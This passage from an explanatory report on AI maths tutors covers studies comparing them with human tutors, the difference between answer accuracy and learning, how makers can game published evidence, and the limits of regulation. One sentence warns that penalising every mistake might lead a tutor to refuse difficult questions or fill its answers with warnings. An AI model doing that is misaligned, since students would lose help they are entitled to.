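Age may explain some of this gap, because the benchmarks covered school subjects and these four chatbots served university students. The only set of real conversations from schools, on Khan Academy maths, averaged 0.68, within the benchmarks' range. But these conversations were selected as examples of effective use, so ordinary pupils may cooperate less.

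Neagu and colleagues think students are sometimes right to ignore a tutor's questions, since someone who has been stuck for hours may just need the answer. A reliability report should show what the tutor does when a student demands the answer. A tutor that scores well with patient, simulated pupils might give in immediately or keep asking questions until the student leaves.

### Accuracy and learning

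A tutor can give correct answers without helping students learn much. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) describes a study that found teaching maths with AI "fast and largely accurate", but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.

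Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or a search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, and both kinds of tutor gave hints instead of answers. The study appeared in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* as *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*. Downes (2026) discusses it in a piece of the same name, and Zhang (2026) reported on it for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*.

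The analysis covered answers from 149 students. Those with a human tutor solved the most problems. After the second round, the AI group reported making more effort than the human-tutored group. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the human-tutored group and 32% of the search group. The number of problems solved measures how well students did with help, which may differ from how well they could do alone a week later.

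Results also depend on the comparison. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy's exercises together with Khanmigo, and their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This small gain may not be due to the AI. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that access to Khanmigo added nothing to the benefit of practising on Khan Academy.

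*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, November 2026) describes two more studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. The original papers are EdWorkingPapers 26-1611 and 26-1598, from Brown University's Annenberg Institute.

The first study followed 6,000 middle school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Nobody assigned students at random, so those who used it more may have been more motivated to begin with.

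For the second study, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 university professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of harm than the Goblins study is of benefit. But the two tools served students of different ages in different ways, so both results could be right.

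Makers should report learning separately from accuracy, preferably using a test that students take later without the tutor. Chalkbeat describes an experiment in which students with an AI tutor worked more slowly but more accurately, and were slightly more likely than a control group to answer similar questions correctly a week later without it. Khan Academy measures whether a student solves the next problem on the same skill in the same session without Khanmigo's help. This is quicker and easy to collect constantly, but it can't show what the student remembers later.

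A maker that reports only one measure can also hide a drawback. When Khanmigo's developers changed the instructions for the part that checks maths, the tutor gave away final answers 85.5% less often, but students' mental engagement fell by 18.1%, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*.

### How a maker can game the evidence

The maker of an AI tutor can publish accurate numbers and still mislead customers by choosing which tests to report. Suppose a tutor gets 4% of questions wrong, and its maker tests it on 20 different sets of 100 questions. There is an 84% chance that at least one set will show an error rate of 1% or less, and the maker can publish only that set. The maker can also grade its own tutor's answers generously, or test an expensive model and give free users a cheaper one.

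A published result can also go out of date when a newer model replaces the one tested. The LearnLM trial used a model Google developed from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the paper advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.1% error rate may not apply to the newer model.

Hidden test questions make good results harder to fake, because the maker can't prepare for them. An independent body should ask them through ordinary student accounts, so the maker can't give the testers a better model. The body also has to keep replacing the questions, because the maker can read every one that reaches its servers.

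Outside evaluators need to be free to publish bad results. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that evaluates school programmes, gives its "Promising Programmes" recommendation to only about 10% of those it tests. One is Maths-Whizz, a maths tutoring program. *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, by the National Foundation for Educational Research, also reported results for pupils eligible for free school meals, who made two additional months' progress. An overall average could have hidden a difference between these pupils and the rest.

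Teachers could record the mistakes they notice, without pupils' names, in a log that the company can't edit. This could quickly show that a tutor keeps misreading graphs, for example. But learners in the planted-error experiment reported few of the errors they met, so a log with few entries may just mean that few people are checking.

Liability gives a maker a financial reason to report honestly. If a company would earn £100,000 by understating its tutor's error rate, and an audit has a 30% chance of exposing the false figure, the penalty has to exceed about £333,000 to make the understatement unprofitable. A school could write such a penalty into its contract. It would be better to penalise false claims about the overall error rate than to penalise every mistake, because liability for every mistake might lead the maker to have the tutor refuse difficult questions or fill its answers with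 warnings.

### What standards and developers promise

Official standards deal with safety in more detail than with wrong answers. *Generative AI: product safety expectations*, which England's Department for Education published in January 2025, covers harmful content, security, privacy and testing, including tests of new versions before release. It did not ask suppliers to publish error rates for each school subject.

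The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It classes AI systems as high-risk if schools use them to evaluate what pupils have learned, including to decide what those pupils should do next. Makers must state these systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act doesn't specify a breakdown by topic, and makers of educational systems can assess their own compliance without an outside body. A tutor that a student uses at home only to get questions answered may not be covered. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

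Some developers also publish their own commitments. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists five values for OpenAI's models: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Critics can judge a dishonest answer against these values. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so a teacher can't use it to find out how often a tutor explains confidence intervals wrongly. For that, a school would need test results for the tutor it is buying.

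These gaps matter more when a government buys tutors for many schools. England plans to provide AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils, but the researchers quoted by Tes call the evidence for it "lacking". Schools Week quotes Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, as saying that any use of AI tutors must be "carefully monitored". The government could make a reliability report a condition of every contract.

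### The case for publishing less

A thorough report is expensive. Checking 300 answers for each of 40 topics at three levels takes 1,200 hours, at two minutes for each of the 36,000 answers. A large company can easily afford that every time it changes its model. A small one might have to delay improvements or leave the market, even if its tutor is better.

Most students would never read the report, since few people check a chatbot's citations. They can still benefit if a teacher or a school's buyer reads it. Publishing may also put honest makers at a disadvantage, because a tutor with a published error rate of 2% can look worse than a rival whose maker publishes nothing. Schools can reduce this problem by treating a missing report as a bad sign.

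These are good reasons to keep reports short and share the cost of testing, but they don't justify publishing nothing. A government or charity could pay for one set of hidden questions and run it on every tutor, so small companies wouldn't need their own. Until then, a small company could check 100 answers in each of the ten topics its students ask about most. At two minutes per answer, that would take about 33 hours and would probably reveal a topic where 12% of the answers are wrong.
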